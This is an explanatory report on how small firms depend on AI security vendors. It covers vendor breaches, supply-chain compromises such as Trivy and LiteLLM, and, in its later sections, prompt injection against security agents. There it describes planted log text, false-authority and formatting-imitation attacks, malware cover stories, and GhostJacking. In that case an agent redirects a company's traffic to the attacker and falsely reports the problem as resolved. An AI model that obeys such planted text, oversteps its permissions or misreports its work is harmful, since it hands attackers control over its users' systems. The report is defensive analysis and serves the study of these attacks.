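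A breach also does more harm to each firm when it hits the vendor's other customers at the same time. The example firm could normally get help from its vendor or a specialist within a day or so, but after a vendor breach, 999 other firms want the same help. If the attack comes in late January, the firm's clients can't easily take their tax returns to another practice, because that practice may be locked out too.

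The result depends heavily on the 1%, which is invented. A firm lowers its risk by joining only if the chance of a breach that reaches every customer is below about 3.1% a year. That chance is hard to estimate for real vendors. The risk-rating company Black Kite found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). But Black Kite sells assessments of suppliers, and most flaws never lead to a breach. Many breaches, like Huntress's, also never reach customers' systems, so they shouldn't count towards the 1%.

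### Limiting the damage

In the last column of the table, the vendor separates its customers into ten groups with different keys, so an attacker who breaks in reaches only 100 firms. This helps only if no single system holds the keys to all ten groups. Klue's connection service handled tokens for many customers, so code planted in one place could collect them. Only the vendor can build this separation, and the office manager can't check whether it has.

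Limiting a vendor's access limits what an attacker who breaches the vendor can do to each customer. Uber had built a separate storage area for its provider's work, and it said the stolen credentials gave access to none of its other systems. The example firm can ask its IT provider to refuse the vendor permission to create new administrators, which the vendor does not need. Refusing permission to block accounts is a harder decision, because it would make a vendor compromise less dangerous but leave nobody able to stop an ordinary intruder overnight.

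Expiring access works best against forgotten credentials, such as the one Huntress blames for the attack on Klue. Klue has since moved its GitHub access to credentials that expire automatically. Expiry helps less against a thief who acts within a day or who takes refresh tokens, as Klue's attacker did, because these let a program obtain new access when the old access runs out. The office manager usually can't choose how long a vendor's token lasts. But once a year, with the IT provider's help, the manager can open the list of programs connected to the firm's email service and remove those the firm no longer uses.

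The firm also needs a tested way to cut the vendor off. Huntress warned that disconnecting a service may not be enough and advised companies to consider ending all the service's open sessions too. The IT provider may hold the only administrator account, and some endpoint protection can't be removed without a code from the vendor's website, which may be unavailable during an attack.

A firm without security experts can still prepare for most of this. It can insist on having its own administrator account and keep the login details in a safe. It can also have its IT provider write one page of steps for disconnecting the vendor, then test them on a quiet afternoon and reconnect afterwards. The office manager can run this test without understanding the steps, because the vendor can confirm whether it still receives the firm's data.

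The office manager would still have to decide when to use the page. On the numbers above, the vendor's protection lowers the firm's risk of a breach by three percentage points a year, so a week without it adds about 0.06 points. That added risk is worth taking if an attacker may be controlling the vendor, so the firm shouldn't wait for a full investigation. But a criminal could send a false warning to get the protection switched off, and that week would be far more dangerous than average. The office manager should therefore first call the vendor or the IT provider on a number from the contract, not one from the email.

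## Harm through the vendor's software and suppliers

Cutting off a vendor won't help the example firm if the vendor's last update has already damaged its computers. A supply-chain incident is harm that reaches customers through what a vendor ships or depends on, whether by attack or by mistake. The thieves who copied SonicWall's backups took data that customers had entrusted to the vendor, but the firewalls kept working. In a supply-chain incident, the product itself may start stealing passwords, crash the computers it protects or stop checking alerts. One attack can involve both kinds of harm, as when REvil broke into IT providers' servers and used them to send a fake update.

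An attacker can insert malicious code into a vendor's software release, the vendor can ship a faulty release, or the vendor can lose something its product needs to run.

### A poisoned scanner

The security company Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free program that searches other software for known weaknesses. The companies that write an accountancy practice's security software might run Trivy, though it is not an AI product and the practice itself has no reason to use it. Developers typically run it in a pipeline, an automated sequence that tests, builds and publishes a program whenever someone changes the code.

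Attackers exploited a misconfigured Trivy pipeline in late February 2026 and stole a powerful token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The thief was apparently a bot. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw, an account on GitHub, the website where many developers store and build their code. StepSecurity found that the account targeted at least seven projects in ten days and ran its own code in at least six. The account's owner claimed it was an autonomous agent running on an Anthropic model. It isn't clear how the access passed from the bot to TeamPCP, the criminal group behind what followed.

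Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. It also didn't replace them all at once, so the attacker may have been able to read some of the new ones, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

On March 19, the attackers used access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also changed old versions of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Developers usually request such a component by a label, such as 0.34.0, which points to one copy of the code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels to poisoned copies and forged the original authors' names and dates. A pipeline that had requested the same version for years now received the poisoned code. About half of the poisoned script's 204 lines stole credentials, and the rest ran the normal scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

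Aqua removed the malicious files that evening, but on March 22 the attackers published two more poisoned copies of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code public. The project's maintainers later apologized in a closing statement for having "failed to adequately protect its supply chain" (Trivy, 2026).

Aqua says there is no indication that the attack affected its commercial products. It says it builds them on separate systems and adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. This is plausible, and the delay alone would have kept out a release that was available for a few hours. But Robert, a blogger who followed the incident over several weeks, pointed out that Aqua has published no outside audit of the separation, and he still recommends a different scanner.

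### From the scanner to an AI gateway

A scanner only needs to read the code it checks, but pipelines often give it access to much more. LiteLLM is a free AI gateway, software that lets a program use models from many companies through one connection. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), its executives explained how the scanner Trivy could reach the keys for publishing LiteLLM. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held both the scanner and the publishing keys. The keys were long-lived, so a thief could use them later from anywhere. The pipeline also didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it accepted the poisoned one.

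On March 24, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library where developers download Python components. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code searched for credentials, including cloud keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers. The second version ran whenever Python started on a computer, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

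A company could receive LiteLLM without choosing it, because other AI tools include it and some automatically fetch the latest version. An AI security vendor that built its agent on such a tool could have been exposed. Anyone using LiteLLM's official packaged copy was safe, because that copy specified the exact version of each of its parts.

By then the attackers had reached Checkmarx, which sells tools that check code for security flaws. Checkmarx (2026) says they broke into its GitHub account on March 19 as a result of the Trivy attack. On March 23, they published malicious versions of two Checkmarx plugins for code editors and two of its pipeline tools. Checkmarx (2026) warned customers that its scans would not detect the compromise, because the malicious code ran alongside their software and wasn't part of it. Checkmarx also couldn't tell which customers the attack had affected, because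 it couldn't see their computers.

By March 27, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) listed compromised components from all three projects and several others. The example firm's office manager could have read the whole list without recognizing any of the names, even while relying on several of the components.

### How much the attackers collected

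In August, CloudSEK (2026), a company that sells threat intelligence, announced that it had identified more than 2,500 potentially affected organizations and 434,000 affected software pipelines. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the second figure counts stolen files and thefts of data, and that it hasn't removed duplicates to find the number of separate pipeline runs, so the figure is wrong as a count of pipelines. The first figure isn't a count of victims either. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* quotes CloudSEK's caution that the figures "describe reconstructed exposure".

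A rival company, Hudson Rock, reached similar numbers from what seems to be the same stolen material. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files and linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 company domains. Almost three quarters of the files therefore have no identified owner. Some of these files contain working passwords, and their owners may not know they need to change them. Small companies are probably overrepresented among the unidentified owners, because a large company's files tend to contain its own domain name.

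Most of the exposure also seems to have come from Trivy, although LiteLLM got more press coverage. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organizations and found that 95% appeared in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. SOCRadar also sells threat intelligence, but it has little to gain from a finding that makes the LiteLLM incident look smaller. Its claim that 40 minutes on PyPI meant "hundreds of thousands of automated installs" is less convincing, because its figure of 3.4 million downloads a day works out to about 94,000 in 40 minutes, and many of those would have been older versions.

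According to The Hacker News, the European Union's computer emergency team concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

### Keys that nobody replaced

The standard advice after such an attack is to replace every credential the malicious code could have reached. Aqua, Checkmarx and LiteLLM all failed to do this completely, even though they employ people who know the advice.

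The attackers used leftover access to Checkmarx twice after the company had begun replacing credentials. They published a new set of malicious tools on April 22 and a malicious plugin for Jenkins, a program that runs pipelines, on May 9. Following Checkmarx's advice didn't necessarily keep customers safe. After the March attack, the company had told them to use version 2.3.33 of one tool "or newer", but in April the attackers published a malicious version 2.3.35. It had also told them to reinstall its editor plugins from Microsoft's marketplace, which was unaffected in March but affected in April. Wiz's *Checkmarx KICS and Bitwarden CLI compromised in fresh supply chain attack* (2026) reported that a tool from the password manager Bitwarden was compromised in the same wave.

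*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces LiteLLM's second incident to May 27, when someone mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company quickly removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody canceled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to get into the system and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. That token gave access to two engineers' tokens.

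Publishing a release normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could publish one together. On October 21, the attacker used one stolen token to start a malicious release and another to approve it. Unlike in March, the malicious version also reached LiteLLM's official packaged copies. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

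Organizations further down the chain have the same difficulty. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, found that some keys from the March theft still worked nearly five months later, although the affected organization insisted it had replaced them. This secondhand account of a few tests doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that a vendor can sincerely tell its customers it has replaced all its keys and be wrong.

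### A faulty update: CrowdStrike in 2024

On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's endpoint protection software, Falcon, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis that August. Falcon consists of a program, which changes fairly rarely, and small files of detection instructions, which CrowdStrike sends out often so that Falcon can recognize new attacks. One type of instruction could check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything for the 21st value, so the mismatch caused no trouble in testing or in use. The new file required a specific 21st value, so Falcon tried to read one that didn't exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed with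 it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction, so someone had to delete the file from each one by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person first had to enter a 48-digit recovery key.

Some customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest release. Their computers crashed too, because that setting applied to the program but not to its instruction files. Even an expert who configured the product carefully could have been unprotected.

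CrowdStrike now sends these files out in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. Microsoft has since required the security vendors in its antivirus partner program to release updates gradually, and has begun testing ways for their products to work outside the kernel. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it disabled, and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled only about 85,000. But delaying the file also leaves the other 99% without protection against the new attack it was meant to detect.

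Releasing an update in stages is less effective when the update is malicious, because malware can steal passwords without crashing a computer. According to SOCRadar, engineers discovered the malicious LiteLLM versions in March only because a bug in the malware overloaded computers. Without the bug, the first customers to receive the release would have noticed nothing wrong, and the vendor would have sent it to everyone else.

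### When the model disappears

Many AI security products depend on a language model from another company, so they can fail even if no one attacks or changes the product itself. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It is unclear whether any security products relied on these models. If any did, their vendors would have had to switch to another model without warning and use it for 19 days.

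The example firm's monthly report listed 3,120 events, so its vendor's agent would review about 2,000 in 19 days. If the vendor lost access to its model, it could switch to an older model or another company's, perhaps within hours. But it would have little time to test the new model, which might misclassify events that the old one classified correctly. The vendor could instead ask its analysts to read everything, but they would soon fall behind if it had hired them on the assumption that AI would close most alerts. Or it could rely on detection rules alone, leaving alerts like the one about São Paulo in a queue. In each case, the office manager might see no difference in the monthly report.

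Vendors rarely lose access to a model because of a government order. Model companies also retire old models, usually with notice, and have outages. A vendor may also cut off a supplier after a breach, as Notion did with Fireworks. A vendor can manage these risks by keeping a second model tested and ready. An AI gateway such as LiteLLM makes switching much easier because the vendor's program uses the same connection for every model. But the vendor then depends on the gateway, and attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice in seven months.

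A buyer can usefully ask what the product does when its model is unavailable and whether the vendor tells customers when this happens. A good answer would be that alerts go to a person, the most dangerous first, and that the vendor notifies customers within a few hours. An office manager can understand this answer and ask the vendor to put it in the contract, but cannot easily test whether it is true.

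### What the example firm can do alone

The usual advice is to update promptly, pin versions, keep a list of components and replace all keys after an incident. Most of this is good advice for people who build software, but the example firm can follow only parts of it.

Prompt updating conflicts with pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a component so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. In the Trivy attack, pinning to a version label didn't help, because the attackers moved the labels. Aqua now recommends pinning to a fingerprint, a long code calculated from the component's contents, because an attacker can't change the contents without changing the fingerprint. The example firm has no pipeline in which to do this. If its vendor's security agent runs in the cloud, the firm can't choose the version.

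A simpler alternative is to wait before installing. After the March attack, LiteLLM's executives planned to do this in their own pipeline. The attacks of 2026 suggest that even a short wait can help.

| Poisoned release | Date in 2026 | How long it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19 | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Checkmarx editor plugins | March 23 | About 13 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24 | About 40 minutes |
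| Checkmarx editor plugins | April 22 | About 8 hours by Checkmarx's account, at least 11 by Wiz's |
| Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins | May 9 | About 31 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 21 | About 1 hour 45 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 40 minutes for packaged copies |

Waiting two days before installing a new release would have avoided every release in the table. It wouldn't have helped with the old Trivy versions that the attackers changed, and it works only if somebody else installs the release first and notices the problem. These are all attacks that people caught, and a quieter one could go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable wait.

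The firm should keep automatic updates on for Windows, browsers and phones, because they often fix flaws that criminals are already using and the office manager can't tell which ones are urgent. For endpoint protection, the firm can ask its IT provider to install new versions on two of the firm's 40 computers a day before the rest, if the product allows it. This costs little and would catch a crash like CrowdStrike's, but the provider should check that the setting also covers detection files, since Falcon's old setting didn't.

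A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names the parts that a program contains. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to make one that covers at least the parts a product uses directly. A vendor with a good list could have searched it for LiteLLM in minutes on March 24. But the list would not have included Trivy if the vendor used it only to build the product, because Trivy would not be part of the shipped software. The example firm has nobody who could read such a list, so it would gain more from a single page, kept by the office manager, that names each product the firm uses, its supplier and a phone number.

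The firm can change its own passwords, cancel the vendor's token and reconnect the vendor with a new one, but it can't replace the keys the vendor uses to publish software or run its cloud systems. After a public warning, the office manager can ask the vendor whether it used the affected component, which of the firm's credentials that component could have reached, and on what date the vendor canceled each one. The dates matter most because LiteLLM had identified its exposed key, and a date for each credential would show whether it had actually been canceled.

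The firm can do the most to prepare for a faulty release, because recovery happens in its own office. It can print the recovery keys for its encrypted disks and store them in the safe, since a copy on a crashed computer would be inaccessible. It can also keep a spare laptop without the vendor's software, switched off except for monthly updates. If the other computers crashed on January 31, the partners could at least use the laptop to file the most urgent tax returns.

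## Prompt injection against security agents

An attacker can sometimes interfere with an AI security product just by trying to log in to a customer's account, without breaking into the vendor or tampering with its software. The cloud service records the attempt, including text the attacker chose, and the vendor's AI reads the record.

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI reads, and the AI treats that text as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so, even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

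Prompt injection works because a language model receives the vendor's instructions and the log entries as one stretch of text, then predicts what should come next. Training can make the model more likely to prioritize the vendor's instructions, but can't guarantee that it will.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the form's contents to the database in a way that stops it from running them as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation between commands and data. He therefore thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and according to CyberScoop some AI companies have admitted the same.

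### Evidence that the attacker writes

A security agent constantly reads records of hostile acts, whereas a recruiter's AI only occasionally processes a hostile CV. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists parts of a log that an outsider can write, including the web address requested, the browser description and the username tried at a login page. Attackers can plant text in these fields even when their attacks fail, because systems log failed attempts too. The same request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it.

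In the São Paulo login, the visitor wrote only the browser description in the log. But an intruder who gets into the account can write much more that the agent will read, such as email subjects, file names and the name of the forwarding rule.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, describe an agent that investigates whenever someone touches a decoy, a set of files that no honest user has a reason to open. They note that a decoy increases the risk of prompt injection if intruders can add files to it, because it invites them to write file names that a defender's AI will read. They recommend separating the fields the cloud provider wrote from those the visitor supplied. Their prototype does this only when it groups events into sessions, and they say this gap should be closed before any real use. None of the six earlier systems they compared treated logs as untrusted, but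 those were mostly research projects, and commercial products may handle logs more carefully.

An attacker can plant text to make the agent class a real attack as harmless or leave it out of a summary. The attacker can also use planted text to make the agent change the customer's systems in a way that helps the attack. An agent with read-only access can't make such changes, but it can still misjudge what it reads.

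### Attacks on judgment

Pandey and Bhujang ran the most detailed test of planted text in logs. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, perform one of three tasks on each log entry, which were to classify it, summarize it or recommend a response. For each task, they generated 200 artificial entries, of which 120 recorded attacks, and added planted text to one field of each attack entry. They tested four styles of planted text against four levels of defense on each task, for a total of 48 conditions.

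A blunt order to disregard earlier instructions, the crudest style of injection, never got the model to class an attack as harmless. The researchers' simulator, built from earlier studies, predicted that it would work 92% of the time, so published results on prompt injection can go out of date quickly. Instructions disguised as encoded data failed on every task. Those entries also contained planted text, so the model could evidently recognize the attacks when that text was not persuasive.

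False claims of authority worked much better. When the planted text claimed to come from a security manager, the undefended model classed 68% of the attacks as harmless. Text that imitated the system's own formatting, to make it look as though the log had ended and a verdict followed, worked on 96% of summaries.

| Defense | False authority, when classifying | Imitated formatting, when summarizing | Average of all styles and tasks | Average using the best style for each task |
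|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% | 68% |
| Marking log text as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% | 43% |
| Marking and filtering | 22% | 27% | 13.2% | 26% |
| Marking and fixed output choices | 33% | 38% | 11.8% | 30% |

The fall in the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8% looks better than it is, because half of the conditions in that average use the two styles that hardly ever worked, which a sensible attacker would avoid. If the attacker picks the best style for each task, as in the last column, the success rate falls from 68% to 30%, and the defense with the lowest overall average is no longer the best.

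Summaries fared worst partly because a summary gives the model more ways to go wrong. A classifier gives a verdict on each entry, but a summary also depends on what the model treats as important, what it leaves out and how strongly it words the rest. In the 96% of cases where the imitated formatting worked, the model almost never called the entry harmless outright. It left the attack out, played it down or wrote that no action was needed. The researchers counted all of these as successes, so the scoring was also broader for summaries than for classification. The broad scoring seems right, because the example firm's office manager, who gets a monthly summary, is no better off never hearing of an attack than hearing that it was harmless.

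Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested whether text planted in logs could get an attacker's email address into a model's summary as the place to report the incident. It succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs on five small, freely available models. With only ten log entries to summarize, one planted entry succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 100 entries, it never succeeded, because the search step that selects entries for the model never picked it.

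The project concluded that smaller organizations may be more exposed because they produce fewer logs. This is plausible but depends on how a product groups events. The example firm has 3,120 events a month, or about 100 a day. A planted line would be a small share of a day's events, but a much larger share of the ten lines that an investigation of one account on one evening might return. An equally narrow search at a large bank would have the same problem.

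### Cover stories and newer models

Newer models resist planted instructions much better, but a false explanation can still mislead them. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a section that never runs to 50 malicious Windows programs. The section falsely described the program as part of a legitimate security product, which would explain why it monitored the keyboard and took screenshots. The analysis system extracted this text along with the program's other features and passed it all to a language model.

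Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had classed 35 of the 50 programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it classed 30 of those 35 as harmless. Planted orders changed none of the 35 verdicts to harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, classed none of the 35 as harmless, but rated 71% and 43% of them, respectively, as less than malicious. The attack may not explain all of these lower ratings, because the researchers chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may have rated some of them lower even without the attack.

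Downgrading a file from "malicious" to "suspicious" can still help the attacker if the vendor's analysts handle malicious files first. How much it helps depends on the vendor, since a well-staffed one might handle both within the hour.

The cover story is false evidence, which also fools human investigators. It isn't prompt injection in the strict sense because it doesn't tell the model to do anything, so even a perfect method of separating instructions from data wouldn't stop it. It would help to check the story against something the attacker can't write. For example, a program presented as coming from a well-known company should carry that company's digital signature, which ordinary software can verify without a language model.

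Criminals and spies have begun to use planted text. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals browser data and saved passwords from Macs. The researchers link the program with high confidence to North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures. These messages imitate the format in which an AI analysis tool might receive its data, apparently to make the tool stop, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

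SentinelLABS belongs to SentinelOne, which sells AI security products. SentinelLABS drew its conclusions from the program's code and doesn't report that the messages fooled any named product. The find is good evidence that a capable group thinks AI analysis is common enough to be worth attacking, but it provides little evidence about whether the attack works. An earlier sample, which Check Point documented in 2025, used a simple planted instruction. According to Choi and colleagues, the models recognized and refused it.

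If an attack like this did succeed, the result would depend on how the vendor treats an unfinished analysis. If the vendor passed the file to a person, the attack would have drawn attention to it. But some products might record that the analysis found nothing, and the program could keep stealing passwords while the monthly report showed no incidents.

### Attacks on action

An attacker can do more with planted text when the agent reading it can change systems. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and fix faults. The logs contained 32 planted commands, many disguised as routine repair notes, and each model was tested on each command five times. The test software intercepted the commands before they could take effect.

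Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in just over half. The agents could run almost any command, so Shah treats the results as an upper bound for products that restrict commands more tightly.

Noticing the attack didn't always prevent risky commands. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials, but in 31 trials it issued a risky command other than the one planted. It issued no risky commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it even when it didn't obey. Llama issued risky commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs. Giving such an agent a customer's passwords is dangerous even without an attacker.

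In August 2026, the Israeli start-up Tenet presented attacks that it calls GhostJacking. In the one most relevant to security work, the attacker targets a company that uses Cloudflare, a service that filters traffic to websites. The attacker sends a web request that Cloudflare is sure to block, with planted text in the browser description. Cloudflare records the blocked request word for word. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the planted text for a genuine finding and, as a supposed fix, changes the records that direct the company's web traffic and email so that both go to the attacker. It then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

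Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Tenet tested it in one laboratory setup, and the company sells protection against misbehaving agents. If it ran exactly ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The agent needed permission both to read the logs and to change the company's settings. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reported that Tenet found at least 48 organizations with a setup that might be vulnerable, six of them in the Fortune 500. That count is more useful than the opening claim of Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, which seems to be based on how many of them use the affected platforms.

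Tenet's test used Sonnet 4.6, the model that never issued a planted command in Shah's test. The two tests used different agents and permissions, which may account for some of the gap. But Shah used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Tenet describes a separate experiment in which one AI session wrote attacks for another and used each refusal to find wording the target would accept. A low score on a fixed set shows how a model handles those attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewording until something works.

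David C suggests watching for failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several. That is good advice for a vendor, but an attacker could also practice in private. If any 40-person firm can buy a product, a criminal can pose as one, buy it, and attack it in their own account until they find wording that works.

Both tests used general-purpose agents with broad permissions, not a commercial managed detection and response product. AI companies have since released stronger models than any of those tested, but the office manager is unlikely to know whether a vendor uses one of them or an older model to save money.

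### When the agent goes looking

Some vendors also use agents to probe customers' systems for weaknesses, and these agents read whatever those systems send back. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set up a hostile web server for such an agent to examine, with a page that presented a command as evidence of a security hole. The agent had orders to exploit any hole it found, so within 20 seconds of first contact it prepared to run the command, which would have given the attacker control of the agent's own computer.

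They report that all 14 variants of the attack succeeded at first, and that none did after they added four layers of defense. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind the tool, so he had a reason to show that the fix worked. The more serious problem is that the researchers knew the attacks when they designed the defense. The result is encouraging for those 14 variants, but attackers will write others. Shah cites 2025 research in which attacks adapted to each defense got past all eight defenses tested.

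The example firm is mainly at risk indirectly, through the vendor's other customers. Suppose the vendor's agent checks the websites of all 1,000 customers every week, and a criminal has broken into a bakery's site. The site could send back planted text that takes over the agent. If the agent's computer holds keys for the other 999 customers, the attack becomes a vendor compromise that exposes them too. A vendor can prevent this by giving the agent a fresh, isolated computer for each customer, with no keys to anything else.

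### Defenses and their limits

Vendors can put labels around untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. This takes almost no effort and helps a good deal in some cases. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, it cut the false-authority attack on classification from 68% to 15%, but it cut the worst attack on summaries only from 96% to 75%. Labels can also make things worse. In the hostile web server test, the model apparently treated a warning label as a sign that the content was trustworthy. A general warning to be skeptical has similar limits. Without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro classed 29 of 35 malicious programs as harmless. In a matching run where Choi and colleagues told it that text inside a program was under the attacker's control, it still classed 15 as harmless.

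Filters look for planted text and remove or block it before the model reads it. Shah tried filters from Microsoft and Google on the 32 planted commands. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, although both caught the same commands when he presented them without the surrounding log. Log entries are already full of technical commands, so a planted one doesn't stand out. David C is wary of filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Pandey and Bhujang's filter made attacks on summaries succeed less often, though they wrote both the filter and the attacks.

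A vendor can also restrict the model to a few fixed answers, such as harmless, suspicious or malicious. This stops planted text from putting a criminal's email address into a report, but the model can still pick the wrong answer. When planted text claimed false authority, the model classed attacks as harmless 33% of the time with fixed answers and marking, compared with 15% with marking alone. The restriction applies after the model has read the planted text, so it can't undo the text's influence.

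Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable, because it works even when an injection succeeds. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends safeguards that don't rely on the model. He also repeats the principle that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Six national cyber agencies, including those of Australia, the US and the UK, made a related recommendation in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by Australia's ACSC in May 2026. It advises splitting the work between agents so that one reads and another acts.

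Using separate agents to read and to act helps only if little information can pass between them. If the reading agent can write free text to the acting agent, it can pass along a planted instruction as its own recommendation. Tenet demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Sentry's own AI read a fake report and adopted the attacker's proposed fix as its conclusion. A programming agent then relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code.

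In the example firm's case, the reading agent could be allowed to pass on only an account number and one of three verdicts. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, would then decide what happens:

- It can end sessions and block sign-ins, but for at most two accounts an hour without a human analyst.
- It can never create an administrator, add a forwarding rule or put an address on a trusted list.
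- It can never close an alert if the account has a new rule that forwards mail outside the firm, whatever verdict it receives.

The first rule limits the damage if an attacker tricks the agent into locking out all the partners on January 31. It also slows the response if someone really has broken into ten accounts, so the vendor needs an analyst on duty to lift the limit. The last rule protects the agent's judgment by relying on a fact recorded by the cloud service, which the attacker can't change with a persuasive browser description. It would have kept the São Paulo alert open. But someone has to think of such rules in advance, and this one would miss an intruder who only reads email and never creates a forwarding rule. Attacks on the agent's judgment are therefore harder to contain than attacks on its actions, and vendors can reduce them but probably not eliminate them. David C advises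 buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

The six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what security agents do, since reading clients' tax correspondence is sensitive and locking out a partner isn't low-risk. The agencies wrote mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they don't compare using an agent with having nobody on watch at night, which is the alternative for many small firms. The NCSC gave more specific interim advice in August 2026. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, it told organizations not to rely on prompting alone and to run agents only in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC also urged human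 oversight and tight limits on access.

### Approval by someone who cannot judge

Shah, Tenet and the six agencies all recommend that a person approve an agent's most consequential actions. This works well if the person can tell a good request from a bad one.

Suppose the example firm's agent sends 40 requests for approval a year, and one of them is caused by planted text. A specialist might refuse 80% of requests caused by planted text and 5% of genuine ones. The office manager can't tell the two kinds apart and refuses 5% of each, perhaps because some arrive on a busy day or sound alarming.

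| | Specialist | Office manager |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests approved over ten years | 2 of 10 | 9 or 10 of 10 |
| Genuine requests refused over ten years | About 20 of 390 | About 20 of 390 |

The specialist stops most of the attacks. The office manager stops almost none and wrongly refuses as many genuine requests as attacks. Any of those genuine requests might have been an attempt to shut out a real intruder. Refusing more often wouldn't help, because the manager would block genuine requests at the same rate as attacks. On these numbers, the firm would be slightly better off without requiring the manager's approval, because all genuine responses would go ahead, even at night when the manager is asleep.

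The request itself makes review harder because it normally comes with an explanation that the agent wrote after reading the planted text. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent acted as though it was fixing a security problem, and its request would presumably have described the action as a fix. Even an experienced analyst might approve that after a quick look. *The blind sentinel* warns that review can become a formality when analysts must approve AI summaries under pressure, and the office manager would rely entirely on the explanation.

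Requiring approval also doesn't prevent most attacks on the agent's judgment. An agent that wrongly classes an intrusion as harmless takes no action that needs approval, so the office manager never receives a request. The firm could require approval for every alert the agent closes, but then its staff would have to review the alerts that it paid the vendor to handle.

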